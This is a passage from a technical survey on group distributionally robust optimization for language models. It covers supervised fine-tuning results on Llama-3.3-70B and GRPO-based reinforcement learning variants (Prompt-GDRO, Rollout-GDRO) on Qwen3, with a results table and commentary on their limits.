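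For supervised fine-tuning, *STaR-DRO* (2026) compares a modified group DRO with ordinary fine-tuning and standard DRO on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The groups are nine categories of label in a structured prediction task. The modified method had a lower validation loss than ordinary fine-tuning in every group, and its loss per group was on average 34.4% below that of standard DRO. Standard DRO also improved on ordinary fine-tuning at this model size. However, a lower loss does not necessarily mean more correct labels.

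### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning also involves choosing where to direct training. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the others. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompts into groups by how often the current model finds at least one correct answer in eight attempts. This method needs no group labels, and the groups change as the model improves.

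The first method, Prompt-GDRO, smooths each group's average training loss over time and gives the group a weight that grows exponentially with the smoothed loss. The second, Rollout-GDRO, keeps the average number of answers per prompt at four but gives some groups more than others. According to the supporting theory, a group's number of answers per prompt should grow with the square root of its gradient variance. If two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 4, they should get about 2.7 and 5.3 answers, which cuts the overall variance by 10% compared with four each. This allocates computation without involving a worst-case distribution, so Rollout-GDRO has little in common with DRO beyond its name.

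The table gives the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts. The models are three sizes of Qwen3, and the baseline is GRPO with equal weights and four answers per prompt.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

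The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points, which the paper reports as relative improvements of 9% to 13%. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so all are probably somewhat optimistic. Some differences on single benchmarks are small. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Prompt-GDRO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 14.4% to 16.0%, a difference of about one problem in 60.

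Those results are all averages. Panaganti and colleagues report worst-group accuracy only in a small, separate study on the MATH benchmark. In that study, the worst group's accuracy on a single attempt was 33.9% under GRPO, 37.7% under group DRO with fixed classes of problems, and 39.6% under Prompt-GDRO.

The main method, Prompt-GDRO, may not help with the hardest prompts. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between the answers to a prompt. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, all four answers are wrong in 81% of cases. The reward signal is then zero, and a large weight has no effect. In the paper's illustration, the extra weight goes mostly to prompts in the sixth to eighth accuracy bins, counting from the lowest. Prompt-GDRO may therefore work mainly as a curriculum that favours problems the model can nearly solve, which would explain why average accuracy rises instead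 of falling.
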